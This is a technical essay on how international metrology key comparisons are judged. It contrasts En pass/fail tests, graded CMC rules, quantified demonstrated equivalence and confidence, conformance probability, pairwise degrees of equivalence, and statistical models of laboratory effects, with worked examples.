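The 1999 arrangement let the institute either withdraw the service or raise its uncertainty. BIPM's *Calibration and measurement capabilities in the context of the CIPM MRA* (2024), also known as G-13, gives it more options. The institute can claim a larger uncertainty, show within six months that it has removed the cause, grey out the CMC or delete it. A CMC that stays greyed out for five years is deleted.

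An institute can settle a dispute quickly by raising its uncertainty, which needs no new review. The chair of the regional technical committee only has to verify that the increase is sufficient. Lowering the uncertainty again requires a full review by the institute's own region and then by the others, and one negative vote in the final round is enough to block it. An institute that raises its uncertainty to end a dispute may therefore be left with the larger figure for some time.

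Neither guideline defines "inconsistent" numerically, for example as an En above 1. En tests the uncertainty an institute stated for the comparison, which can differ from the uncertainty in the CMC that its customers rely on. In the 20-litre comparison, INMETRO could have missed the reference value by 1.9 mL, with an En of nearly 7, and still have been within the 2 mL it promised its customers. The consultative committees have had to decide for themselves how to relate the comparison uncertainty to the CMC.

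### A graded rule in photometry

The committee for photometry and radiometry, CCPR, has the most explicit rule. BIPM's *Guidelines for the evaluation of CMC claims in light of comparison results* (2023), which metrologists call CCPR-G8, gives the smallest uncertainty that an institute may claim for a new CMC after a comparison. It has two cases:

- If |dᵢ| is less than k·u(dᵢ), the claim must be at least k·uᵢ.
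- If |dᵢ| is greater than k·u(dᵢ), the claim must be at least k·uᵢ + (|dᵢ| − k·u(dᵢ)).

Suppose an institute states a standard uncertainty of 0.5%, and its deviation is 1.5% with a standard uncertainty of 0.6%. (The deviation can be more uncertain than the result if, for example, the result did not contribute to the reference value.) With k = 2, the deviation's expanded uncertainty is 1.2%, which the deviation exceeds by 0.3%. The institute must therefore claim an expanded uncertainty of at least 1.0% + 0.3% = 1.3%. It must also add a meaningful component to its uncertainty budget to account for the increase, rather than only raising the total.

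The cutoff matters much less here than in a plain pass/fail rule, because the minimum claim rises only slightly for an institute that fails narrowly. The minimum claim is 1.0% at a deviation of 1.19%, 1.01% at 1.21%, and 2.2% at 2.4%, where En is 2.

The increase is slightly smaller than a strict tester would want. Assuming the institute was independent of the reference value, stating 1.3% from the start would have given it an En of about 1.03, which still narrowly fails. It would have had to state about 1.35% to pass.

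The first case also discourages institutes from stating a large uncertainty just to pass. Even after passing, an institute can't claim an uncertainty below k·uᵢ, so any extra uncertainty it states for the comparison also raises the minimum it can advertise for its service.

A spectral comparison may cover dozens of wavelengths, and a few deviations will probably exceed the limit by chance. CCPR therefore ignores the excess if it affects no more than one point in 20, shows no obvious pattern and is not too large. It makes no allowance when there are fewer than 20 points. The condition on size, as BIPM published it, seems to contain a misprint. It requires the outlying points to satisfy |dᵢ| − (k + 1)·u(dᵢ) > 0, which with k = 2 would allow a deviation of four standard uncertainties but not one of 2.5. The inequality sign should presumably be reversed, so that only deviations between two and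 three standard uncertainties are allowed.

CCPR-G8 covers only new claims. An institute whose existing CMC conflicts with a new comparison has the four options in G-13 instead.

### Length, mass and flow

Other committees rely more on discussion. In length measurement, Lewis and Eves (2022), in *Running of MRA comparisons in length metrology*, class any En above 1 as a poor result. The pilot must discuss it in an Executive Report, a separate document that only the participants and the committee see, and examine whether it affects a CMC. The institute proposes a corrective action, such as an internal audit, a follow-up comparison or a long-term greying-out, and the pilot usually waits six months before finalising the report to allow time for it. If an institute does nothing, the matter goes to the committee's CMC group, then to the regional organisation's quality committee, the full length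 committee and finally the JCRB.

The length committee also checks for inflated uncertainties. If an institute's uncertainty in the comparison is much larger than its CMC, the pilot has to investigate.

It also has a 2002 rule for arithmetic mistakes that shows the testing view at its most useful. If correcting a mistake turns a poor result into a good one, the corrected result goes into the Final Report and the claimed uncertainty stands. But the institute must also find out whether the same mistake affected certificates it had already issued to customers, which it might never do if it treated its deviation only as an estimate.

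However, the length committee has not made a formula the sole test of whether results support a CMC. In 2011 its working group recommended that pilots use common sense as the ultimate requirement when judging this, and in 2015 the committee asked for guidance on what counts as a significantly discrepant result.

In mass and related quantities, CCM's template calls for pilots to give information on every result whose deviation exceeds its expanded uncertainty (an En above 1). Its test of whether a CMC is supported, though, is that the deviation should be smaller than the CMC uncertainty. For 20 litres, INMETRO's deviation of 0.0015% was well inside its CMC of 0.010%. This simple check leaves out the uncertainty of the deviation, so an institute with a small CMC could fail it because the travelling object was unstable.

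CCM's working group on fluid flow, WGFF, has softened the cutoff by treating an En between 1 and 1.2 as a "warning level". *WGFF usage of En-Values* (2025), a set of CCM workshop slides, argues that this is reasonable using Bayes factors, which here compare how well the data fit the hypothesis that a claimed CMC is correct and the hypothesis that it is not. In calculations on real and simulated comparisons, the evidence was sufficient to reject a claim only when En was above 1. Unstable travelling meters are a familiar problem in fluid flow, and Toman, Mickan and colleagues, in *Pass / Fail / Inconclusive Criteria for Inter-Laboratory Comparisons*, propose a third verdict for comparisons that cannot settle whether a claim is correct.

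An institute with an En of 1.1 would therefore get a warning if the comparison were in flow, and would be included in the Executive Report if it were in length. In photometry, with the uncertainties in the example above, its minimum claim would rise from 1.0% to 1.12%. Each committee can treat its own institutes alike, but the same En has different consequences in different fields of the CIPM MRA.

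## The objection that it states agreement and gives no verdict

Soon after the CIPM MRA began, Steele, Wood and Douglas (2001), three metrologists at Canada's National Research Council (NRC), argued that a key comparison is a poor basis for a pass/fail test. In *Confidence levels and confidence intervals for key comparisons to facilitate MRA decisions*, a paper for the thermometry committee, they wanted customers to learn from comparisons how closely two institutes agree, with a separate decision on whether that is close enough.

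Their first complaint is statistical. An En test assumes that an institute's true deviation is zero and checks whether the measured one is too large to be chance. Repeating the test makes it more informative, because averaging the results reduces chance deviations but not persistent ones. But institutes repeat a key comparison only every few years and lack the resources to do it more often. Each verdict therefore rests on one deviation, which is weak evidence whether the institute passes or fails.

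The second complaint is that failures lead to arguments. Some institutes will fail by chance, and one that fails narrowly and may lose its listing in the public database can be expected to "mount an energetic campaign for special treatment".

A fail verdict alone also leaves out useful information. INMETRO's micropipette result failed the En test, but the deviation and its uncertainty show that INMETRO agreed with the reference value to within about 0.9 µL, which may be enough for many customers. Steele and colleagues say that even an extreme outlier can support an entry in the database if the institute claims a suitably larger uncertainty.

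### An interval for agreement

*Quantifying demonstrated equivalence* (Wood and Douglas, 1999) proposed a way to express agreement as one number, the quantified demonstrated equivalence (QDE), and the 2001 paper develops it. The QDE uses the same two inputs as a pairwise degree of equivalence, the difference d between two results and its standard uncertainty u(d).

The method assumes that if two institutes repeated their comparison many times, the new differences would follow a normal distribution centred on the measured difference d, with standard deviation u(d). QDE is the half-width of the interval around zero that would contain 95% of these differences. The interval is centred on zero because customers expect the two institutes to agree, whereas an ordinary expanded uncertainty gives an interval centred on d.

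Finding the exact value takes a numerical search, but this approximation is accurate to about half a percent:

QDE ≈ |d| + [1.645 + 0.3295 × exp(−4.05 × |d| / u(d))] × u(d)

When d is zero, the bracket is about 1.97, so QDE is close to the usual expanded uncertainty. When d is large, the exponential term vanishes and the bracket falls to 1.645, because nearly all of the scatter outside the interval is then on one side. In a normal distribution, 5% of values lie more than 1.645 standard deviations above the centre.

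For the invented institutes A and B, d is 3.0 and u(d) is 2.24, so QDE is 3.0 + 1.645 × 2.24 = 6.7. The conventional pairwise value is −3.0 with U = 4.47, so its interval runs from −7.5 to +1.5. A customer who wants to know how far apart the two institutes might be can read it directly from QDE but has to work it out from the interval.

Every pair of results has a QDE, however far apart they are, so no institute can fail. An institute also cannot improve its QDE by stating a larger uncertainty, as it can with En, because a larger u(d) always makes QDE larger.

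### Confidence in a claim

The second measure, quantified demonstrated confidence (QDC), starts from an interval and gives a probability. It is the probability that a repeat of the comparison would put the two results within one institute's claimed expanded uncertainty, U, of each other:

QDC = Φ((U − |d|) / u(d)) − Φ((−U − |d|) / u(d))

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a value from a standard bell-shaped distribution is below z. The second term is usually tiny.

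The two institutes have different QDCs if they claim different uncertainties. A claims U = 2 and B claims U = 4, so the same difference of 3.0 gives a QDC of 31% for A and 67% for B. A's QDC is low partly because B is imprecise, and it would have been only 63% even if their results had been identical. Steele and colleagues conclude that comparing two institutes directly can't provide convincing evidence about the claim of the more precise one.

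A QDC therefore can't be judged against a target of 95%. Two independent institutes that state equal uncertainties can reach at most 84%, and only when their results coincide. If their stated uncertainties are also correct, their QDC will average 68% over many comparisons.

### Eleven laboratories and a mercury cell

The data in the 2001 paper come from a comparison by Euromet, the European organisation that preceded EURAMET. A sealed mercury cell travelled among eleven laboratories. Mercury's solid, liquid and vapour coexist at a fixed temperature of about −38.8 °C, which thermometry laboratories use as a calibration point. Each laboratory measured the difference, in thousandths of a kelvin (mK), between the travelling cell and its own mercury standard.

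This was not a CIPM key comparison, and Steele and colleagues chose it as a typical case without major anomalies. They used the weighted mean in place of a reference value and gave it zero uncertainty. This is reasonable for comparing laboratories with one another, because an error in the reference value cancels. Using the mean's actual standard uncertainty of 0.03 mK changes the QDCs by at most two percentage points. All the figures below are theirs except En, which is calculated from them.

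| Laboratory | Deviation (mK) | Expanded uncertainty (mK) | Size of En | QDE (mK) | QDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab 1 | +0.01 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 95% |
| Lab 2 | +0.01 | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.28 | 95% |
| Lab 3 | +0.03 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 94% |
| Lab 4 | −0.09 | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 82% |
| Lab 5 | +0.13 | 0.17 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 70% |
| Lab 6 | −0.11 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 85% |
| Lab 7 | +0.18 | 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 72% |
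| Lab 8 | +0.13 | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 81% |
| Lab 9 | −0.02 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 95% |
| Lab 10 | −0.08 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 93% |
| Lab 11 | −0.41 | 0.31 | 1.32 | 0.67 | 30% |

Ranking the laboratories by QDE gives a different order from ranking them by deviation. Lab 4 is nine times as far from the reference value as Lab 1, but it has the smaller QDE because it measured more precisely.

Labs 4 and 5 both pass against the reference value, but they are on opposite sides of it and 0.22 mK apart. The expanded uncertainty of that difference is 0.23 mK, so their En with each other is 0.96, which is also a pass. Their QDCs are much less encouraging. Repeated differences would scatter around 0.22 mK with a standard deviation of about 0.12 mK. Lab 4 claims an expanded uncertainty of 0.16 mK, which is half a standard deviation below the centre of the scatter, so only 31% of repeats would be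 within it. The figure for Lab 5 is 37% because its claimed uncertainty is slightly wider.

Steele and colleagues treat this as a strong warning about conventional acceptance criteria. The warning is fair, in that an En just below 1 guarantees little, but 31% sounds worse than it is because Lab 4 could not have scored above about 82% with Lab 5 even if their results had been identical.

Lab 11's QDC with the reference value is 30%, almost the same as Lab 4's with Lab 5, but Lab 11 fails because its En is 1.32. The verdicts differ because En divides the difference by its expanded uncertainty. For Labs 4 and 5, that uncertainty is about 1.4 times Lab 4's claim because both laboratories contribute to it. For Lab 11, it equals the laboratory's claim because the reference value has no uncertainty here.

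Lab 11 would not necessarily lose its listing under their approach. Its QDC would be 50% if it claimed 0.41 mK instead of 0.31 mK, and 95% if it claimed 0.67 mK, which is its QDE. The photometry committee (CCPR) has a graded rule that also gives 0.41 mK, because it adds the excess deviation of 0.10 mK to the original claim of 0.31 mK.

Steele and colleagues tested the effect of giving the reference value a standard uncertainty of 0.16 mK, the standard deviation of the eleven results. Lab 11's QDC rose only from 30% to 35%, while Lab 1's fell from 95% to 79%. They take this as an argument against inflating the reference value's uncertainty to accommodate outliers. Calculating En strengthens their case, because Lab 11's would drop from 1.32 to about 0.9, turning a fail into a pass without any new measurement.

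### Each institute's own threshold

The three still allowed for decisions. They suggested that each institute set a minimum QDC of x% and accept another institute's CMC only if the comparison gives at least that value. The QDC could be calculated against the reference value or, preferably for legal and political reasons, against the accepting institute's own result. They did not recommend a value for x.

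Steele and colleagues also hoped to measure how much institutes rely on other evidence, such as laboratory visits and earlier comparisons. Suppose Lab 6 accepted Lab 5's claim, which has a QDC of 33% with Lab 6's result, but rejected Lab 4's, which has a QDC of 76%. They would say that other evidence had contributed at least 43% confidence to Lab 6's decisions. Subtracting probabilities like this is rough, but it would at least expose decisions that the comparison alone can't explain.

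However, a minimum QDC is also a pass/fail test. For a given ratio of uncertainties, QDC falls steadily as En rises, so any value of x corresponds to a cutoff in En. An En of 1 corresponds to a QDC of 28% when the two uncertainties are equal and independent, and to 50% when the reference value is exact. An institute that falls one percentage point short of x would have as much reason to campaign as one with an En of 1.05. But with a minimum QDC, the accepting institute has to say how much confidence it requires. Since one negative vote in the final round can block a new CMC, the strictest threshold might end up applying to everyone.

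### Whether QDE counts the deviation twice

A supporter of testing could reply that QDE counts the same deviation twice. If Labs 4 and 5 stated correct uncertainties and have no persistent difference, chance alone could explain the 0.22 mK between their results. In repeated comparisons, 95% of their differences would then be within 0.24 mK of zero. QDE is 0.41 mK because it adds an allowance for scatter to the 0.22 mK, which may itself be scatter.

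Steele and colleagues anticipated this objection. They say the metrologist who made a measurement expects a repeat to be distributed around the value already reported. The critic replaces that expert opinion with an untested assumption that the repeat would be distributed around the reference value. To justify this assumption, an institute would have to repeat the key comparison often enough to establish its average to within a small fraction of its stated uncertainty, which no institute can do.

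The objectors are right that one comparison can't show that the true difference is zero. But it also can't show that repeats would centre on the first result. That depends on which errors persist from one measurement to the next, and in thermometry many do. *Comparison of ITS-90 realizations from 13 K to 273 K* (Imbraguglio, Steur and Sparasci, 2020) gives uncertainty budgets for France's LNE-CNAM and Italy's INRIM. At the mercury point, LNE-CNAM had a standard uncertainty of 0.28 mK. Repeatability contributed only 0.03 mK, and the largest component, 0.22 mK, was the uncertainty in the value of the triple point. If LNE-CNAM measured again with the same cell, it would probably make much the same error and get a result close to the first.

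But the Canadian method describes a different kind of repeat, in which the laboratory randomises every component of its uncertainty. Such a repeat would also replace the errors behind the first result, so its results would centre on the true value. Someone who knows only the reported results has to allow for scatter from both the unknown true difference and the new errors. For Labs 4 and 5, that would widen the 95% interval for repeated differences from 0.41 to about 0.50 mK.

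QDE is easier to defend as a statement about the true difference between two institutes' standards. Given only a measured difference of 0.22 mK and its standard uncertainty of 0.12 mK, the true difference is within 0.41 mK of zero with about 95% probability. This interpretation counts nothing twice, because the measured difference is the best estimate and the uncertainty describes how far off that estimate could be. Someone with good reason to think that the two standards agree would want a narrower interval, but that reason would have to come from outside the comparison.

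In its 2026 guide, CCT adds that degrees of equivalence should include any dark uncertainty if they are meant to predict a future result. A pilot could include it in u(d), but the figures for the mercury cell are based only on the laboratories' stated uncertainties.

### A better verdict instead of none

Malengo and Bich of INRIM, in *Conformance probability in the assessment of Calibration and Measurement Capabilities* (2022), also reject the En cutoff, but they want to replace it with a better rule. They point out that an En within the limit means only that the deviation isn't surprising if the institute's claim is true, not that there is a 95% probability that the institute meets its claim.

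They compare reviewing a CMC to checking whether a product is within tolerance. The institute's claimed expanded uncertainty is the tolerance, and the reviewer calculates the probability that the reported value was within that distance of the true value. This probability, which they call the conformance probability, comes from a bell-shaped distribution centred on the measured deviation, with the uncertainty of the reference value as its standard deviation.

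At an En of exactly 1, the conformance probability can take almost any value. It is 50% if the reference value's uncertainty is negligible. If the reference value is independent of the institute's result and equally uncertain, the expanded uncertainty of the deviation is 1.41 times the institute's claimed uncertainty. The institute can then pass with a deviation 1.41 times its claim, and the probability is 20%. Correlation raises the probability. It is 84% if the reference value is 0.8 times as uncertain as the institute's result and the correlation between them is also 0.8.

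Malengo and Bich would require a probability of at least 50% that accepting an institute's claim is right, and would raise the claimed uncertainty until the claim met that minimum. They think 50% is too low, because accepting a claim at that level is as likely to be wrong as right. Their objection would apply to the common practice of widening a claimed uncertainty until it equals the deviation, which would give Lab 11 an uncertainty of 0.41 mK.

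They tested the idea on a comparison in which 14 institutes measured the internal diameter of a ring. One institute deviated by 0.081 µm, which was within its claimed uncertainty of 0.094 µm, but it failed with an En of 1.1 because correlation had reduced the uncertainty of the deviation to 0.077 µm. Its conformance probability was 68%, so they would have accepted it. Another institute deviated by 0.459 µm, with a claimed uncertainty of 0.54 µm. It narrowly passed with an En of 0.9, although its conformance probability was 99.8%.

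QDC for that second institute is only about 62%, because it includes the institute's own uncertainty in the scatter of future results. Malengo and Bich don't discuss QDC, but they consider it meaningless to use an institute's uncertainty both as the tolerance and as part of the scatter. Their objection is reasonable if the question is whether the reported result met the claim. But QDC concerns the next result, which is the one a customer who sends in an instrument will receive. Which measure is better for that customer again depends on how much of the institute's error persists.

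### Use since 2001

The 2020 comparison between LNE-CNAM and INRIM is one published use of QDE. The two institutes calibrated the same thermometer at eight temperatures between 13.8 K and 273.16 K and reported the QDE at each, under the name d₀.₉₅. They hadn't registered the comparison with the CIPM. The differences between their results were all smaller than the combined standard uncertainties.

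The printed QDEs are too large, however, because Imbraguglio and colleagues multiplied the bracket in the formula by an extra factor of about 2. At the triple point of water, where the two results were identical and the combined standard uncertainty was 0.20 mK, they gave 0.78 mK, while the 2001 formula gives 0.39 mK. Near 17 K, they gave 9.3 mK, while the formula gives about 5.5 mK. The factor looks like a correction for limited degrees of freedom, which should be about 1 here because the paper assumes infinitely many. Two of its constants, 0.283 and 0.717, add up to exactly 1, so they most likely used 1.96 where the formula needed a ratio to 1.96. The mistake doesn't affect their finding that the two institutes agree, but it makes the agreement look about half as close as it was.

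Official temperature comparisons use the conventional numbers, a deviation and its expanded uncertainty at the 95% level, as on BIPM's database page for CCT-K9 and the comparisons linked to it. NRC itself reported results this way in *SIM.T-K9.1*, a comparison of thermometers with Peru's INDECOPI. The Peruvian deviation at the freezing point of tin was −2.12 mK, with U = 3.9 mK. The report concluded that the two institutes were compatible and that the results verified INDECOPI's intended claims. It could also have given the QDE, about 5.3 mK.

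The thermometry committee (CCT), which received the 2001 paper, uses neither QDE nor QDC in its 2026 guide. It endorses the principle that degrees of equivalence are mainly for identifying participants with unusual results. But it has taken up some of the same concerns. It warns that tests on small data sets have little power to detect a real problem, and it counts a result as inconsistent only if the difference is both statistically significant and large enough to matter in practice. The committee would have to decide how large that is, and the guide gives no figure.

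## The view that only pairs have a clear meaning

Testing an institute's deviation, or turning it into a QDE, assumes that the deviation estimates a definite quantity. Blaza Toman of NIST and Clemens Elster of Germany's PTB dispute this in *Critical Assessment of Current Practice in the Analysis of Key Comparison Data* (2013). They find the CIPM MRA's definition of a unilateral degree of equivalence ambiguous because it leaves open what quantity the number estimates. The difference between two institutes does not have this ambiguity, so they would judge equivalence from pairs alone.

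### What a deviation estimates

In the invented comparison, A's deviation was −0.83. As the difference between two published numbers, −0.83 is exact and needs no uncertainty. The expanded uncertainty of 1.15 makes sense only if −0.83 estimates something unknown, and the CIPM didn't say what. NIST makes a similar point in a description of Toman's work with Elster, saying that for many experiments the definition has no clear statistical interpretation, which makes the uncertainty hard to evaluate.

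The deviation could estimate how far A's standard is from the weighted average of all the participants' standards, or it could estimate A's laboratory effect, a persistent error specific to A that its stated uncertainty may not cover. A footnote in CCPR-G8, BIPM's photometry guideline, allows both readings, but the two can differ greatly for an institute like A, whose own error pulls the weighted average towards it.

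### Why the results cannot locate the true value

Toman and Elster's remedy is to write down a statistical model and say which quantity in it the degree of equivalence estimates. A simple model of this kind is

xᵢ = μ + βᵢ + eᵢ

Here μ is the true value of the object, βᵢ is institute i's laboratory effect, and eᵢ is the rest of its error, whose likely size the stated uncertainty describes. Now add any constant c to the true value and subtract it from every laboratory effect:

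(μ + c) + (βᵢ − c) + eᵢ = μ + βᵢ + eᵢ = xᵢ

Every result stays the same, so we cannot distinguish the two situations by analysing the results alone. Statisticians call this an identifiability problem. If we ignore the eᵢ, each row below fits the results of 10, 13 and 12 perfectly.

| True value | A's effect | B's effect | C's effect | B's effect minus A's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | +3 | +2 | +3 |
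| 12 | −2 | +1 | 0 | +3 |
| 13 | −3 | 0 | −1 | +3 |
| 20 | −10 | −7 | −8 | +3 |

More participants would not help, because each adds an unknown effect along with its result. Repeating the measurements would not help either, since that only reduces random errors.

The last row looks absurd only if you already believe that three national institutes wouldn't all be 7 or more units too low, and that belief doesn't come from the data. Toman and Elster conclude that measuring consistency with the true value requires prior knowledge or additional assumptions. Bayesian methods can supply these, but the answer then depends on what the analyst assumed, and generally isn't the degree of equivalence that the MRA describes. Metrologists have kept working on such models. For example, *Analysis of a regional metrology organization key comparison* (Cox and Shirono, 2023) deals with "model-based unilateral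 degrees of equivalence".

The thermometry committee, CCT, assumes that the results, as a group, centre roughly on the true value, and it wants measurement methods to be understood well enough to justify expecting this. It says that if the results were all too high or too low, no statistical procedure that relies on the data alone could detect it. Under this assumption, its 2026 guide defines the reference value as the best estimate of the true value that the comparison can give.

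Earlier participants were more cautious. In seven of the eleven temperature and humidity comparisons that CCT lists, they wrote that the reference value was only a common baseline, or otherwise played down its meaning. In the CCT-K4 report, they wrote that the value "has no physical meaning". The 16 participants in CCT-K3, which compared platinum thermometers, published no reference value. According to *A Survey of Key Comparisons* (Hornikova and Guthrie, 2006), they thought readers might mistake it for a redefinition of the international temperature scale. Five had wanted a reference value but withdrew their objections so that the report could be completed.

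### Why pairs avoid the problem

Subtracting one laboratory effect from another cancels the constant c, so the last column of the table is always +3. Whatever the true value is, B's standard gives results about 3 units higher than A's, subject to the uncertainty of that difference.

A pairwise value also doesn't depend on how the participants chose the reference value. Hornikova and Guthrie, who surveyed 85 key comparisons, point out that the set of institutes judged equivalent can depend on the kind of reference value used, as happened with the gear measurements. The choice can also change long after the measurements. In May 2013 the committee for radioactivity measurements replaced the simple average with a form of weighted mean (CCRI(II), 2013). The committee also allows the reference value to change when more institutes take part. Either change can alter an institute's published deviation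 even if that institute has measured nothing new, but the difference between any two existing results stays the same.

In some comparisons, a unilateral value is already a kind of pairwise value. Thomas explains in *The BIPM key comparison database (KCDB)* that the reference value in BIPM's ongoing comparisons in electricity and length is the value of BIPM's own standard. Each deviation is the difference between a national standard and that one physical standard, so Toman and Elster's objection is weak for these comparisons.

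A pairwise value may have a clear meaning, but its uncertainty can be difficult to calculate. CCT declines to give a universal formula because the uncertainty depends on the route the travelling objects took, on correlations and on any dark uncertainty.

### Agreement does not carry over

The official texts use the word "hence" to get from consistency with the reference value to consistency between institutes, but a small calculation shows that the second doesn't follow from the first. Suppose ten institutes each state a standard uncertainty of 1, their errors are independent, and the reference value is the mean of their results. The mean has a standard uncertainty of 0.32, so each institute's deviation from it has an expanded uncertainty of 2√(1 − 0.1) = 1.90.

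If one institute's result is 1.5 below the reference value and another's is 1.5 above it, both pass. But the two results disagree, because they are 3.0 apart and the expanded uncertainty of their difference is 2√2 = 2.83. The group test doesn't detect this either. If the other eight results are exactly at the reference value, the chi-squared sum is 4.5, below the limit of 16.9.

Two institutes can also agree closely with each other when only one of them passes against the reference value. If their deviations are 1.8 and 2.0, the first passes and the second fails. The second would have to explain its result and the first would not, although their standards are almost indistinguishable.

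CCT likewise says in its guide that the MRA gives the false impression that consistency with the reference value implies consistency between pairs. But if two institutes both pass against a weighted mean that includes their independent results, their En with each other can't exceed about 1.41, so "hence" is wrong as a strict inference but not wildly misleading in this common case. Labs 4 and 5 in the mercury comparison only just agreed with each other.

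Two institutes that both agree with a third don't necessarily agree with each other either. If three institutes each have u = 1 and their results are 0, 2 and 4, the middle one agrees with both of the others, because a difference of 2 is less than 2.83, but the outer two differ by 4 and disagree. Small differences that each count as agreement can add up to a disagreement, so a list of agreeing pairs doesn't automatically sort institutes into separate groups.

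### Validating the largest group

Toman and Elster propose a method that needs no reference value. It uses the pairwise values to find subsets of institutes that are equivalent to one another. One may then choose the largest subset, and the CMCs of its members count as validated.

For the 20-litre vessel, all 28 pairs agree if the usual limit of 1 for En is applied to each pair, so the eight institutes form one group. The pair closest to the limit is Brazil's INMETRO and China's NIM, whose results differ by 0.67 mL with an expanded uncertainty of 0.69 mL.

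The six gear results are much harder to sort. If the errors are independent, 12 of the 15 pairs agree, but B disagrees with C and D, and C disagrees with F. The largest group in which every pair agrees has four members, and there are three such groups.

| Group | Left out | Chi-squared sum |
|---|---|---|
| A, D, E, F | B, C | 3.2 |
| A, B, E, F | C, D | 4.5 |
| A, C, D, E | B, F | 6.6 |

All three sums are below 7.8, the limit for four results, so each group is consistent. Size alone doesn't settle which group to choose, and the choice determines whether B, C, D or F has its claim validated. The first group has the lowest sum and contains exactly the institutes that pass against the weighted mean, which would be a sensible reason to choose it.

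A and E are in every group, partly because their stated uncertainties are fairly large (1.5 and 2.0 µm). C stated the smallest uncertainty and is in only one group.

### Objections to relying on pairs

The most common complaint about pairs is that there are too many of them. With n institutes there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so ten institutes have 45, and the 16 in CCT-K3 have 120 at each temperature they all measured. A table that size is too large to take in at a glance, but most readers don't need all of it. A Portuguese regulator who wants to know about Brazilian certificates needs one number, and one who wants to know about every country needs only the column for Portugal's IPQ.

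A more serious difficulty is false alarms. CCT warns that the more pairs one tests, the more likely at least one test is to give the wrong answer. Even if the ten institutes in the calculation above have no laboratory effects and have all stated their uncertainties correctly, at least one of the 45 pairs will differ by more than 2.83 in about 60% of comparisons. The largest group of mutually agreeing institutes then excludes at least one institute, although every institute's claim was right.

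Raising the limit for each pair from 2.83 to 4.47 would reduce that risk to 5%, but institutes at −2.2 and +2.2 would then count as equivalent. A pilot would have to choose between often excluding sound institutes and missing fairly large disagreements.

The largest group can also be wrong. Suppose six of the ten institutes use the same method, which gives results 5 units too high, while the other four use a better method and get correct results. The six agree with one another and form the largest group, so the four lose their validation. A reference value calculated as the mean of all ten results would also be wrong, by 3 units. Hornikova and Guthrie note that a reference value doesn't reveal subgroups that agree among themselves but not with the majority, whereas pairwise values do. Here, pairwise values would show the pilot that there were two groups, but deciding which one is right would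 take a study of the methods.

Users also want a link to the SI. The uncertainty in a CMC describes how close a calibration should be to the true value. Agreement within the largest group can't confirm that calibrations are that close, because Toman and Elster's own argument about shifting the effects applies to the whole group. If every member's result is 5 units too high, every pair still agrees.

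They reply that nobody needs to quantify consistency with the true value to assess equivalence between laboratories. For trade this seems right. The Portuguese regulator needs a Brazilian litre to match a Portuguese one, and an error common to both countries doesn't affect the match. But such an error does matter to a physicist who compares a measured value with a theoretical prediction. A reference value can help the physicist only if the participating institutes' results centre on the true value, which CCT assumes and the comparison itself can't test.

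### Pairwise values in official practice

The CIPM gave both kinds of degree of equivalence equal standing in 1999, and CIPM MRA-D-05, the earlier guidance on comparisons, also defined both. At first, BIPM's database included both too. In April 2005, Thomas described a typical set of results as having a "matrix of equivalence", with a blue part for deviations from the reference value and a yellow part for pairs. The yellow part was usually too large to read easily, so BIPM split it into smaller tables, each showing all the institutes relative to one of them. Such a table was roughly the column that the Portuguese regulator would want.

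Even then, pairwise values were optional in practice. Of about 350 sets of results, 45 gave the equations instead of pairwise values. The graphs showed only the blue part. Seven sets had no reference value, so their only degrees of equivalence were the pairwise values.

Leaving out the yellow part, the matrix of pairwise values, loses information. Steele and colleagues had called the matrix the most complete summary of a key comparison, and warned in 2001 that readers generally can't reconstruct it from the deviations because of correlations. The radiation committee nevertheless decided in 2011 that pairwise values no longer needed to be published as long as the method was explained. The explanation is enough to calculate them for a reader who also has the covariances. The covariances can matter in this field because many results are linked through the same BIPM reference system and share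 part of its uncertainty.

BIPM's current guideline, G-11, does not mention pairwise values, although according to Possolo the draft that his task group reviewed, dated 5 November 2020, did. BIPM probably removed them within about two months of that draft, because the revision history of version 1.1, dated 18 January 2021, lists only corrected flowcharts since version 1.0, issued a week earlier. BIPM gives no reason in the guideline.

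Possolo's group, which included Toman, restored pairwise values as an option in its 2021 proposal. Version 1.1 of the guideline states without qualification that the CIPM's key comparisons deliver a reference value, although the 1999 arrangement allows exceptions. The group's draft restored the exception for comparisons like CCT-K3 and said that pairwise values could still be calculated for them. The JCRB closed the matter without revising the guideline, so it continued to omit both the pairwise option and the exception.

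The 1999 definition still applies, so pairwise values remain part of the arrangement, but the database rules no longer require them. Under G-11, pilots must supply a list of degrees of equivalence, defined only as deviations from the reference value. G-11 also refers to a graph of the same numbers. The database page for the temperature comparison CCT-K9 follows this pattern. Committees can still include pairwise values, as CCT does in its guide.

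A customer who wants the difference between two particular institutes may therefore have to open the Final Report. BIPM (2026) expects these reports to be easier to find now that it hosts them itself. If the pilot didn't include pairwise values, the customer has to work out the difference and its uncertainty from the report's other figures.

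## The view that the meaning comes from a statistical model

Toman and Elster turned to pairs of institutes because the CIPM never said what a deviation estimates. Kacker and colleagues at NIST had noticed the same omission in BIPM's publications ten years earlier, but they kept using the deviation. In their view, the analyst must first write down a model of how the institutes' results relate to the true value, and this model determines what the deviation and its uncertainty mean. The same deviation of −0.83 is a chance error under one model and an estimate of an institute's persistent error under another.

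### No effects, random effects, systematic effects

The simplest model has no laboratory effects:

xᵢ = μ + eᵢ

In this model, each institute measures the true value μ with an error eᵢ that averages zero and has a standard deviation equal to the stated uncertainty uᵢ. The weighted mean is then the best reference value, and every deviation has an expected value of zero. As Kacker and colleagues point out, every degree of equivalence in BIPM's database, small or large, would then be an estimate of zero. The expanded uncertainty covers only how far the deviation is likely to be from zero by chance. That is all an En test needs, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know how large an institute's persistent error is, because the model includes no such error.

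The random-effects model adds a laboratory effect, βᵢ, to the right-hand side of that equation. The effects come from one bell-shaped distribution, centred on zero, whose standard deviation is the dark uncertainty, τ. Each result then has a variance of uᵢ² + τ². For the invented institutes A, B and C, a common method (explained below) gives a τ of 0.53, which moves the reference value from 10.83 to 10.93 and widens A's interval. The expected deviation is still zero, because each institute would draw a new effect in each imagined repeat of the comparison, and these effects would average to zero.

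Kacker and colleagues see no disadvantage in using this model instead of the first, because the two coincide when the results show no extra scatter. But they call the model "conceptually faulty" for key comparisons, because the participants are particular national institutes, not a random sample from a large population of laboratories. Their effects also may not follow a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero.

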